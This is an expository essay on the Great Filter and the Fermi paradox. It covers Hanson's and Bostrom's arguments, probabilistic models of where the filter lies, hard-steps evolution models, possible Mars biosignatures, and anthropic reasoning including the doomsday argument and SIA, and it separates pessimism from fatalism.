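# Fatalism and agency in arguments about the long-run future of intelligence

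## What is the Great Filter, and why does it raise the question of fatalism?

The Great Filter is the step, or series of steps, so improbable that almost no dead matter in the universe ends up as a civilisation spreading through space. Astronomers have found no visible sign of any civilisation beyond Earth, an absence known as the Great Silence. Yet the observable universe contains around 10²² stars, and many planetary systems are much older than the Sun's. If life often began, and often led to civilisations that spread, signs of them ought to be visible by now. So at least one step must be very hard. It may lie in humanity's distant past, for instance in the origin of life, or in the future, in which case nearly every civilisation that reaches humanity's present level fails to get much further.

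If the Great Filter lies in the future, the forecast is grim. People can respond either by working harder to prevent disaster or by turning to fatalism, the view that an outcome will be the same whatever anyone does, so trying is pointless.

### Hanson's argument

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions where all the aliens were, and astronomers have argued about the question ever since. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) turned it into an argument about the human future.

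Hanson first had to show that the silence is surprising. Life on Earth has moved into every niche it could reach, and he expects humanity's descendants to do the same with planets, stars and galaxies once they can travel there. Even if most of them prefer to stay at home, a few willing colonists are enough. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom 2008) estimates that self-copying probes could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or in perhaps twenty million at a hundredth. Both times are short compared with the billions of years that evolution takes to get from the first cells to intelligence.

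Some critics object that the search for other civilisations has barely begun. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, a review of the idea a quarter of a century on, answer that an explosive wave of colonisation would have been easy to detect by now. This is a fair answer, but it covers only civilisations that expand on a vast scale. They also note that signs of technology like Earth's today are hard to detect across astronomical distances, so the failure to find any is weak evidence about civilisations that stay small.

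Hanson then lists the steps between a suitable star and visible colonisation, without claiming that the list is complete:

1. the right star system, including organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces itself, such as the molecule RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
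9. a colonisation explosion

Biologists have plausible accounts of how life took each of the early steps, and in those accounts no step looks especially unlikely. Technological optimists have a plausible account of the last step. Together, these accounts predict visible activity across the sky, which we don't see. At least one account must therefore be wrong, and at least one step must be far harder than it looks.

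It matters a great deal whether the filter is early or late. If it is early, humanity has already passed the hardest steps. If it is late, those steps are still ahead, and they stop civilisations at roughly the present human level of technology ("human-stage civilisations" for short). Hanson argues that optimism about the human future competes directly with optimism about how easily life evolved. Showing that a past step was easy rules out one of the places where the filter could safely have been.

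He also calculates how an early filter might be enough. He counts about nine hard biological steps (a different tally from the list above), then adds the chance of a suitable star and planet and the chance that humanity neither destroys itself soon nor permanently bans colonisation. If each of these eleven conditions has about a one in a hundred chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is 10⁻²². With 10²² stars in the observable universe, that leaves roughly one success.

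Even if nearly all of the filter is behind us, what remains can be very dangerous. Ten of the sum's eleven factors lie in the past, but the remaining one still gives humanity a 99% chance of failure.

### The same argument in three letters

In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, Verendel and Häggström (2015) write the argument as a product, *Npq*. *N* is the number of planets that could support life, *p* is the chance that such a planet produces a human-stage civilisation, and *q* is the chance that a human-stage civilisation becomes visible across the universe. The product is the expected number of visible civilisations, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

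Astronomers see none, which suggests that *Npq* is at most about 1. If planets succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance of seeing no successes is close to *e*^(−*Npq*). This chance is 37% when *Npq*, the expected number of successes, is 1, under 1% when it is 5, and about two in a billion when it is 20.

Now take a toy universe with only a million suitable planets and hold *Npq* at 1 or below:

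| Chance *p* of reaching the human stage | Expected human-stage civilisations | Largest *q* that fits the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 (no late filter needed) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

If *p* rises by some factor, the upper limit on *q* falls by the same factor. The limit is far lower for the real universe than for the toy one. Verendel and Häggström take *N* to be perhaps 10²². If even one planet in a billion reached the human stage, there would be ten trillion such civilisations, and *q* could be no more than about one in ten trillion.

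Much of the gloom about *q* depends on how people read it. It measures the chance of spreading visibly, which differs from the chance of surviving. Hanson notes that if travel between the stars is effectively impossible, humanity would have good chances of survival but little prospect of leaving the solar system. A tiny *q* implies doom only if civilisations fail to spread because something ruins them.

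### Why Bostrom hopes that Mars is dead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes that further claim explicit. He describes the filter as a probability barrier, and thinks it unlikely that many civilisations exist but none spreads through space, since a single one that did would be enough to fill the galaxy. A late filter would then have to be an existential catastrophe, in which an intelligent species, whether humanity or another, goes extinct or suffers a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. A collapse that set a civilisation back a thousand years would not explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, because the civilisation would have ample time to recover.

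Bostrom therefore hopes that space probes find no life on Mars, the conclusion that made his essay well known. "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit," he writes. If probes found microbes that had arisen independently of life on Earth, life would have begun twice around one star. It must then have begun many millions of times across the galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the filter. Something like a trilobite would be worse news, because it would also rule out the evolution of multicellular life as the filter. A vertebrate fossil would be the worst, because it would leave hardly any past step that could be the filter. Bostrom argues that Earth cannot serve as the test case because all observers, however rare, will find that intelligent life arose on their own planet.

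Two terms from probability theory make the reasoning exact. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the rule that the posterior equals the claim's prior probability conditional on the evidence, which is the prior probability of the claim and the evidence together divided by the prior probability of the evidence.

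Some invented figures illustrate the rule. Suppose someone assigns 80% probability to the hypothesis that life almost never begins and humanity has an even chance of spreading. She assigns the other 20% to a late filter, meaning that life begins easily but practically every civilisation then fails. Her expected value for *q* is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Scientists then find life on Mars that arose independently. Suppose the probability of such a find was one in a thousand if life almost never begins, and one in ten if it begins easily. Her posterior probability for the late filter is then 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.0008), or about 96%, and her expected value for *q* falls to about 2%.

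The drop depends on what she believed beforehand. Verendel and Häggström ran calculations of this kind with several priors. When they treated the difficulty of the early steps as unrelated to that of the last step, the discovery of life elsewhere lowered the expected value of *q*, as Hanson and Bostrom had argued. They then tried a prior on which a universe is either favorable to complexity at every level or unfavorable at every level, and the same discovery raised it. They consider that prior too extreme to be a good choice, but it shows that Bostrom's conclusion needs an assumption about how the steps relate.

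The evidence may yet come from Mars, where NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a sample named Sapphire Canyon in July 2024 from a rock with spots of a kind that microbes produce on Earth. CP24's *NASA may already have proof life once existed on another planet* (2026) quotes a member of the rover's science team who calls it the first find on Mars to qualify as a "potential biosignature". Chemistry without life could also have made the spots, and the rover lacks the instruments to determine which did. *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026) describes organic carbon that is ambiguous in the same way. NASA has cancelled the programme that was to bring Perseverance's samples to Earth, but China plans to collect its own with Tianwen-3, due for launch in 2028. Even a clear sign of life would not complete Bostrom's argument, because rocks could have carried microbes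 between the two planets. Hanson points out that, if they did, we would learn little about how hard it is for life to begin.

### Two lessons from one forecast

If the filter lies ahead, Hanson writes, our prospects are bleak, "but knowing this fact may at least help us improve ..." He says people should search out scenarios such as nuclear war and ecological collapse and take them more seriously than they otherwise would. They might protect ecosystems even at a substantial cost to economic growth, be especially careful with physics experiments that could conceivably destroy the world, and give much higher priority to sealed habitats where some people could survive a great disaster. He recommends taking more care the larger the remaining filter is.

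Bostrom takes a different tone on the same supposition, writing that "we must relinquish all hope of ever colonizing the galaxy." He adds that humanity must fear an early end, because it has no reason to think it will be luckier than most other species at its stage of development.

The Great Filter entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, describes two opposing implications of evidence for a late filter. Such evidence could justify more effort to prevent existential catastrophe, or it could indicate that the problem is intractable, given that no civilisation so far has solved it. The entry adds that it would be surprising if the evidence made no difference either way.

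Hanson and Bostrom do differ, but less than the quotations suggest. Hanson is writing about how a warning can be useful, while Bostrom is writing about what to expect. Bostrom never recommends giving up. In the same essay, he calls the study of existential risks extremely important and neglected, and he wants Mars exploration to go ahead because even bad news would be informative. "All hope" is also stronger than his argument supports, since a filter that stops almost every civilization still leaves some chance of getting past it.

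### Fatalism and its neighbours

Much of the confusion here comes from failing to distinguish pessimism, agency and fatalism. Pessimism, in this sense, is the belief that a bad outcome is likely. A learner driver facing a test that four in five candidates fail is a pessimist if she thinks she will probably fail, and on those figures her pessimism is sensible. She may also think that ten more hours of practice would raise her chance of passing from 20% to 35%. That difference of fifteen points comes from her agency, the capacity to make an outcome more or less likely through one's choices. If she were a fatalist, she would deny that practice could make any difference to the result.

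Determinism, by contrast, is the thesis that, given how things stand at one time, natural law fixes everything that happens afterwards, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*. The learner could accept this and keep practising, since her practice may help cause her to pass. Resignation, finally, is an attitude. A resigned learner cancels her lessons and waits for the test, perhaps because an argument has persuaded her or because she is tired.

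According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, "fatalism" commonly refers to resignation before something that seems inevitable, while philosophers usually mean the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, describes the sense that matters for the Great Filter, in which human choice has no influence on future events. He finds this idea "barely coherent" on its face and suspects that it merely expresses resigned acceptance.

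In *Pessimism*, the philosopher Mara van der Lugt calls it deeply mistaken to equate pessimism with fatalism or giving up, and names Albert Camus as a pessimist who was also politically committed. She grants that people convinced that things will get worse whatever they do may end up doing nothing, but adds that the same is true of people convinced that all will be well. In *Hopeful Pessimism*, she treats fatalism and self-serving resignation as the things to avoid.

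At most, a late filter would justify extreme pessimism, and even that is disputed. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), hold that the silence gives no ground for pessimism about human survival, and Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, thinks that one can be hopeful about both finding other civilisations and humanity's future. But suppose the pessimists are right, and *q* is one in a million. That figure describes how often human-stage civilisations succeed, just as the learner's 20% describes how often candidates pass. A particular civilisation might still be able to raise its own odds to two in a million, or to one in ten, by acting differently from the rest. Concluding from a tiny *q* that effort is pointless requires a further premise, that nothing humanity could do would change its chances. Hanson plainly rejects that premise, and Bostrom's remark about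 luck is a much weaker claim.

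## Does the silent sky show that the filter lies ahead of us?

The silent sky limits only the combined probability of all the steps from dead matter to a visible civilisation. It doesn't show which steps are improbable. The best-known attempt to divide the improbability between past and future steps puts nearly all of it in the past.

### Multiplying best guesses

Astronomers who estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way usually start from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors:

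*N* = *R*\* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*

*R*\* is the number of stars the galaxy forms each year, *f*ₚ is the fraction of stars with planets, and *n*ₑ is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. Life begins on a fraction *f*ₗ of habitable planets, becomes intelligent on a fraction *f*ᵢ of those, and becomes detectable on a fraction *f*꜀ of the planets with intelligent life. *L* is the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. Astronomers know the first two factors fairly well. People commonly use a single best guess for each of the others, then multiply all the factors together.

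In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord object that using a single number for each factor implies complete certainty about it. Their toy example multiplies nine factors to give the chance of a civilisation at each star. In it, we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it holds none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly draws all nine factors at random from the full range and multiplies them, the galaxy comes out empty 21% of the time.

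The average is still 100, but the median draw gives only about nine civilisations. A minority of draws, some with tens of thousands of civilisations, raise the average. If a few factors are low together, the product can fall below one, and multiplying best guesses leaves out all of these cases.

The authors then applied the method to the Drake equation itself. Published estimates of *N* run from 0.0003 to 100 million, so they first drew each factor at random from the values researchers had proposed for it. They then set their own ranges, most of which are modest, but the range for the origin of life is enormous. The chance that life starts on a planet depends on how long suitable conditions last, how much suitable material there is and how fast the right reactions happen. The time could vary a thousandfold, and the volume of material by a factor of 10²⁰ or more, since the chemistry might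 work throughout an ocean or only in thin films near volcanic heat.

The reaction rate is the least certain of the three. A medium-sized protein that had to find its folded shape by random search would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because they evolved to, but evolution had not shaped the chemistry that came before life. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" therefore gives the number of origins per planet a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, around a generous median of one.

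| Estimate | Average *N* | Median *N* | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, resampled | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| The authors' own ranges | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |
| Own ranges, given no civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 2.5 million | 0.19 | 53% | 39% |
| Own ranges, given that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 0.072 | 8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 99.6% | 85% |

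These are statements about what people can reasonably believe, since nobody has measured the chance that life begins. But they remove most of the surprise, because someone who gave even a 30% chance to an empty galaxy has little to explain when the galaxy looks empty.

### How the silence divides the blame

As the table shows, finding no signals from a thousand stars hardly changes the estimates, while the absence of alien settlers changes them a great deal. In both cases, the main change is to the estimate of how often life begins (*f*ₗ). Across the kinds of evidence considered, the median for *f*ₗ dropped by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation fell by at most half. The paper concludes that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct.

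A simple example shows why. Suppose there are 10²² planets. The chance that a planet produces a human-stage civilisation is either one in ten or one in 10³⁰, with even odds. The chance that such a civilisation then becomes visible is either one in ten or one in ten million, also with even odds. If the early steps are easy (one in ten), there should be at least 10¹⁴ visible civilisations, whichever chance of becoming visible is right. The silence therefore rules out easy early steps, but it leaves the two chances of becoming visible equally likely.

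If the lower late figure is also one in 10³⁰, the silence rules out only the combination in which both stages are easy. Three equally likely combinations remain, and two of them have a late filter, so the probability of a late filter rises from a half to two thirds.

The result is reassuring because the assumed ranges allow far smaller values for the past factors than for the future ones. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord acknowledge that their conclusion can fail if the uncertainty about the past factors shrinks below seven orders of magnitude, or if *f*꜀ turns out to be radically uncertain. Within their ranges, only the origin of life could be rare enough to leave the observable universe empty. If life begins everywhere and every other factor is at the bottom of its range, there is still an average of one civilisation per 100,000 galaxies, which adds up to a great many across billions of galaxies.

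They do have a reason for keeping the late range narrow. A danger that destroyed 99% of civilisations would do little to explain the silence, so a late filter has to stop practically every civilisation, whatever its biology or politics. This is a good reason to doubt a late filter that works by destruction, but a weaker reason to doubt that interstellar travel is infeasible.

Critics also object that resampling published guesses only recycles guesswork. Sandberg and his co-authors use the guesses as a picture of what the field believes, and they think its range is too narrow because researchers are overconfident. Their second method, which doesn't rely on published guesses for the origin of life, gives a higher chance that we are alone. Another objection is that the factors may rise and fall together, as Verendel and Häggström had pointed out. Sandberg and his co-authors modelled two ways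 this could happen, microbes travelling between planets and gamma-ray bursts sterilising whole regions, and found that neither changed their results much.

The prior on the origin of life is the most vulnerable part. Raising its middle value by ten orders of magnitude makes little difference, because the lower tail extends much further. Evidence against the tail would matter more, and Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, offers some. Microfossils 3.7 billion years old give odds of 3 to 1 that life starts quickly on Earth-like planets, and carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago give 9 to 1. A recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things dates from 4.2 billion years ago raises the odds to 13 to 1. Someone who started with even odds would then put the chance that life starts slowly at 7%. Kipping adds that Earth-like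 conditions may be rare.

Kipping's evidence is when life began on Earth. Researchers disagree about whether the fact that it began here at all is evidence of anything. The physicist Brandon Carter held, as Bostrom does, that it is not, because every observer lives on a planet with life. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises a reply by Whitmire, who says we should ask how probable life on Earth was before anyone knew of it. On that view, our existence is evidence that life begins easily.

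### The timing of evolution

If life begins easily, an early filter would have to lie somewhere between microbes and people. Carter argued in 1983 that something along the way is hard. Intelligent life took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet unfit for complex life in about another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars are unrelated processes, so we have no reason to expect them to take similar lengths of time. If evolution typically needed much less time than the Sun allows, we would probably find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it typically needs much more, nearly every planet runs out of time before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late, as it did on Earth.

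Hanson illustrates the mathematics with a lock-picker who has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. She will almost always fail, and the last column below covers only the rare cases in which she opens all five.

| Dials on the lock | Hours it usually takes | Average hours when all five open in time |
|---|---|---|
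| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

On average she also has 0.24 hours left at the end. When she succeeds, a lock that usually takes 100 hours opens as fast as one that usually takes ten. We can therefore learn very little from a survivor's history about how hard the hard steps were. We can learn something about how many there were, because each hard step and the time left over tend to take equal shares of the window. Hanson found five roughly comparable intervals in the fossil record, of about 0.5, 2.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 billion years. He cautioned that large complex cells appear in the record just when oxygen was building up in the atmosphere, so their timing may be due to the oxygen rather than a lucky step.

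Carter at first proposed only one or two hard steps because he expected the biosphere to last about another 5 billion years. Later climate models cut that to roughly one billion. Less remaining time implies more hard steps, and Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) raised his estimate.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned the argument into a Bayesian calculation. Sandberg and Drexler also worked on this paper, so it is not a wholly independent check. The team used the dates of up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For each, they started with a prior that favours no particular order of magnitude for how long the transition usually takes, then corrected for the fact that only planets where intelligent life evolved have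 observers who can date these transitions.

In one version with three transitions, the prior assigned a 27% probability to an Earth-like planet having a better than one in a hundred chance of producing intelligence in time. The fossil dates cut that to 0.2%, and about 94% of the posterior went to chances below one in a trillion. The dates are strong evidence against quick transitions, but they fit slow and extremely slow transitions equally well. The authors therefore say that the estimate of how far the chance falls below one in a hundred depends heavily on the prior. Intelligence would look even moderately likely only if they assumed in advance that no transition typically takes longer than some tens of billions of years, and they see no justification for that assumption.

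*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes our arrival near the end of Earth's habitable window as only weak evidence that intelligence evolves slowly. The calculation also assumes that our own existence is not evidence about how common observers are. The result largely reverses under the rival self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more observers.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reject Carter's starting point, which was that he could think of no reason for evolution to have been delayed. They reply that geologists can easily point to one, the lack of oxygen. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and an open fire needs nearly 90% of it. The atmosphere reached such levels for good only about 400 million years ago, so humans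 could not have lived during the first 91% of Earth's history. They may therefore have appeared late because Earth took that long to become habitable for them.

They also doubt that the supposed hard steps happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without trace, or the first to take it may have occupied the niche and shut out the rest. *Paulinella*, a genus of amoebae with three known species, acquired its own photosynthetic organelles from bacteria some 100 million years ago, repeating a step that biologists had long treated as unique. If it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would have known that the step happened twice.

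Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which the last two transitions could begin only once there was enough oxygen. This made quick transitions much more plausible, but over 60% of the probability still fell on chances below one in a trillion, because a step that happened quickly once may still be a fluke. Mills and colleagues claim only to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

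The alternative that Mills and colleagues propose is less clearly good news. They treat the Great Filter as resting on the hard-steps model, and so as weakened by doubts about that model. But Hanson's argument starts from the silent sky. If no step from microbes to humans is hard, there are fewer places in our past where the filter could be, so it is more likely to lie ahead of us. Mills and colleagues leave two ways to avoid this conclusion. Few planets may start with the right size and chemistry to build up oxygen, which would itself be an early filter. They also report that most people who search for alien signals object that the search has barely begun.

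In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) reintroduce hard steps, but at different points: the genetic code and symbolic language. Each step requires a code and something to interpret it, which are useless without each other. In a cell, genes specify the machinery that reads them, so both had to arise together and keep each other stable. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths can achieve this. Humanity has passed both thresholds, so this too is an early filter. They call the proposal a conjecture, and they give a reason why the steps might be hard but don't yet estimate how hard.

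### Silence without a late filter

Hard steps also make it puzzling that we appeared so early, and Hanson later built a different explanation of the silence on that puzzle. If a planet needs *n* hard steps, its chance of completing them grows with the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to succeed. Many small stars will shine for hundreds of billions of years or more, so if their planets are habitable, nearly all advanced life should arise long after today.

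Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, answer that there is a deadline for new civilisations to arise. In their model some civilisations are "grabby", meaning they expand at a common speed, visibly change whatever they occupy, and stop only where they meet one another. Once they fill the universe, no empty space is left for a new civilisation to arise in, so anyone who sees an empty sky must be early.

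The model has three inputs: the number of hard steps, estimated from Earth's history; the rate at which grabby civilisations appear, estimated by treating our own date as typical; and the speed at which they expand, inferred from the fact that we don't see any. Slow expanders would leave large visible patches in the sky. If they expand at more than about three quarters of the speed of light, the light from their territory arrives only a little before they do, and most places that could see them coming have already been overrun. On these inputs, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe, and our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

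That explains an empty sky without anything that destroys young civilisations. It also implies that discovering quiet neighbours would be a bad sign. Suppose grabby civilisations grow out of quiet ones that last a million years on average. For us to expect even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy, the chance of a quiet civilisation turning grabby would have to be below about one in 10,000. For us to expect one to be active there now, the chance would have to be below about one in ten million. Hanson and colleagues call such figures bad news for humanity. If quiet civilisations are very rare, the chance need not be low.

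The doubts about hard steps also apply to this model, because without hard steps humans no longer look so early. The model also assumes that expansion is visible. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any civilisation. This limit could keep civilisations from spreading far through the galaxy without necessarily destroying them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considers civilisations that send out automated probes too discreet for us to notice. It still holds that the simplest explanation for finding no probes is that no old civilisation arose near enough to send them, because other explanations need many independent civilisations to show the same restraint.

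Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, ask the narrower question of how likely we would be to have picked up a signal by now. In their model, planets move at random between having no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age", and sometimes slip back. Contact requires another planet's Space Age to overlap with the 65 years of ours, allowing for the time signals take to travel. Even with plenty of habitable planets, the median chance of contact was below 42% across the settings they tried. It fell below 6% when planets generally needed about 4.5 billion years to reach the Space Age, as Earth did. This helps considerably to explain why radio telescopes have detected nothing, but it has little bearing on Hanson's argument, which concerns colonisation.

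Models that place the filter ahead of us tend to assume, rather than show, that the early steps are likely. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) interprets the silence as a limit on how long civilisations last. Its main analysis assumes that every Earth-like habitable planet eventually produces intelligent life, so only the lifetimes of civilisations can explain why we see none. The paper finds that if fewer planets produce intelligent life, lifetimes of more than 5,000 years are also consistent with the silence.

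### Would microbes on Mars be bad news?

The possible biosignature that Perseverance scientists reported in September 2025 would test these arguments if it proved to be a sign of life that arose independently of Earth's. In June 2026, *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules* (Thompson, 2026) reported that the rover's data confirmed macromolecular carbon, meaning large carbon-based molecules, in the Bright Angel rocks. *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?* (Gohd, 2026) described hundreds of detections of organic material in two mudstones. According to Inyama, only samples returned to Earth can settle whether life made these molecules, so the find remains only a possible biosignature in late 2026.

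If a laboratory confirmed that life began independently twice around our sun, this would remove most of the lower tail of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's estimate of how readily life begins, and with it their main reason for placing the filter in the past. But only some of the probability would move to a future filter, because the filter could also lie between microbes and humans. In an invented example, the filter starts with a 60% chance of being the origin of life, a 30% chance of lying between microbes and humans, and a 10% chance of lying ahead of us. The discovery has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the origin of life is the filter, and a one in ten chance otherwise. After the discovery, the three probabilities become about 1.5%, 74% and 25%. A future filter is then two and a half times as likely as before, but still less likely than one between microbes and humans. If the starting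 30% and 10% were swapped, the probability of a future filter would rise to 74%.

The answer therefore depends on how hard the steps from microbes to people seem compared with the steps still ahead. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the best quantitative support for a filter between microbes and people. They modelled a case in which life may have begun almost at once and complex cells arrived much later, and found only a 16% probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than 1% chance of completing both steps in time. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) also argues, informally, that technological species might be rare even if life is common, because evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce one. If Mills and colleagues are right, there is much less reason to place the filter there, and what reason remains depends on how few planets ever build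 up oxygen.

The answer also depends on how the difficulty of the early steps relates to that of the late ones. Verendel and Häggström's prior tied the two together, which made finding life elsewhere good news, though the good news may be slight. In the simplest prior of this sort, a planet's chance of reaching the human stage (*p*) always equals a human-stage civilisation's chance of becoming visible (*q*). With 10²² planets and a silent sky, neither can be much above one in 100 billion. Finding life would raise *q* towards that limit, but not above it.

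## Does the fact that we exist make a late filter more likely?

The evidence so far has come from the sky, rocks and models of evolution. Some philosophers also use as evidence the fact that we exist as observers at a particular place and time. They call this anthropic reasoning. The best-known example is an argument that humanity will end early, and it involves no claims about aliens.

### The doomsday argument

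*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* recounts that Carter thought of the argument but never published it, and that the philosopher John Leslie later developed it at length. The argument rests on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the assumption that you should reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in some reference class, meaning the group you count yourself among. Here, the reference class is all humans who will ever live.

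*How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, by the demographic research group PRB, estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. Anyone born recently therefore has a birth rank, or place in the order of all human births, near 117 billion. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live must be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that the two look equally likely. At today's rate of roughly 140 million births a year, humanity would reach the smaller total in about 600 years and the larger one in about 1.4 million.

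A randomly picked human has a one in 200 billion chance of having exactly your rank if the total is 200 billion, and a one in 200 trillion chance if it is 200 trillion. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times as probable on the smaller total, so even odds between the two totals become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a probability of only 1% should finish at about 91%.

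PRB's figure is rough because it has no population data for more than 99% of the time humans have existed. The imprecision hardly matters here because every rank within a given total is equally likely, so any rank below 200 billion gives the same odds.

The choice of reference class matters much more. If the class is everyone born before 2100, both possible futures contain about the same number of members, so the odds don't change. If our descendants change so much that they fall outside the class, "doom" may mean only that people like us have been replaced. *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens* asks why the class should include *Homo sapiens* but not Neanderthals. If the class includes other intelligent species, a filter that stops only humans can't explain why we live so early in cosmic history, because many later observers might still belong to it.

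Adding aliens to the reference class can also remove the argument for a purely human doom. If 10²⁰ of them exist whatever happens to us, the class is almost the same size whether humans number 200 billion or 200 trillion. But if every civilisation shares the same fate, so that each produces either 200 billion people or 200 trillion, the factor of 1,000 comes back, and SSA still makes a filter that stops everyone more likely.

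The self-sampling assumption (SSA) doesn't specify which reference class to use, so people can usually find one that blocks the doomsday argument or one that preserves it, depending on which conclusion they want.

### A rival assumption that cancels it

The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives a possible world more weight the more observers in your situation it contains. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, illustrate this with an example of Leslie's. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms.

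Before you see your room number, SIA gives odds of 100 to 1 for tails, since tails creates a hundred times as many people. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. The probability of this was 1 on heads and 1 in 100 on tails, so the odds return to even. Under SSA, you would start with even odds and finish at 100 to 1 for heads.

The doomsday argument works out the same way. SIA favours the larger human total by 1,000 to 1 because that total contains 1,000 times as many people, and your early birth rank then favours the smaller total by the same factor. The two factors cancel, leaving the odds you had before considering your own existence.

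SIA has other attractions. It needs no reference class beyond the observers who might be you, and it gives the answer most philosophers favour in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. In that puzzle, experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory after each waking. When she wakes, SIA gives heads a probability of one third, because tails leads to two wakings that could be this one. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that every view except SIA must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

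### How doom comes back

Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, showed that the self-indication assumption (SIA), a proposed answer to the doomsday argument, leads to another doomsday argument when applied to the Great Filter. If the filter is late, many planets reach our stage and then fail, whereas hardly any get this far if it is early. Late-filter worlds therefore contain far more observers in our situation, so SIA favours them.

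The cancellation fails because the two arguments compare different kinds of worlds. In the original doomsday argument, each possible world contains exactly one person with your birth rank, and the worlds differ only in how many people come after you. In Grace's argument, the worlds differ in how many people ever reach our position.

The table shows three ways of producing the same silent sky in a universe with 10²² suitable planets. As before, *p* is the chance of reaching the human stage and *q* is the chance of then spreading visibly. Each row gives an average of one visible civilisation.

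| Where the filter lies | *p* | *q* | Human-stage civilisations | Relative weight under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all behind us | 10⁻²¹ | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Half behind, half ahead | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| Almost all ahead | 1 in 10 | 10⁻²¹ | 10²¹ | 10²⁰ |

These weights can outweigh almost any prior. Grace imagined someone who thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that half the filter lies ahead, and who otherwise expects a future filter to stop at most nine in ten civilisations. She says SIA would still leave this person fairly confident that half the filter lies ahead. With the table's figures, prior odds of one to a billion become about 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of roughly 91%.

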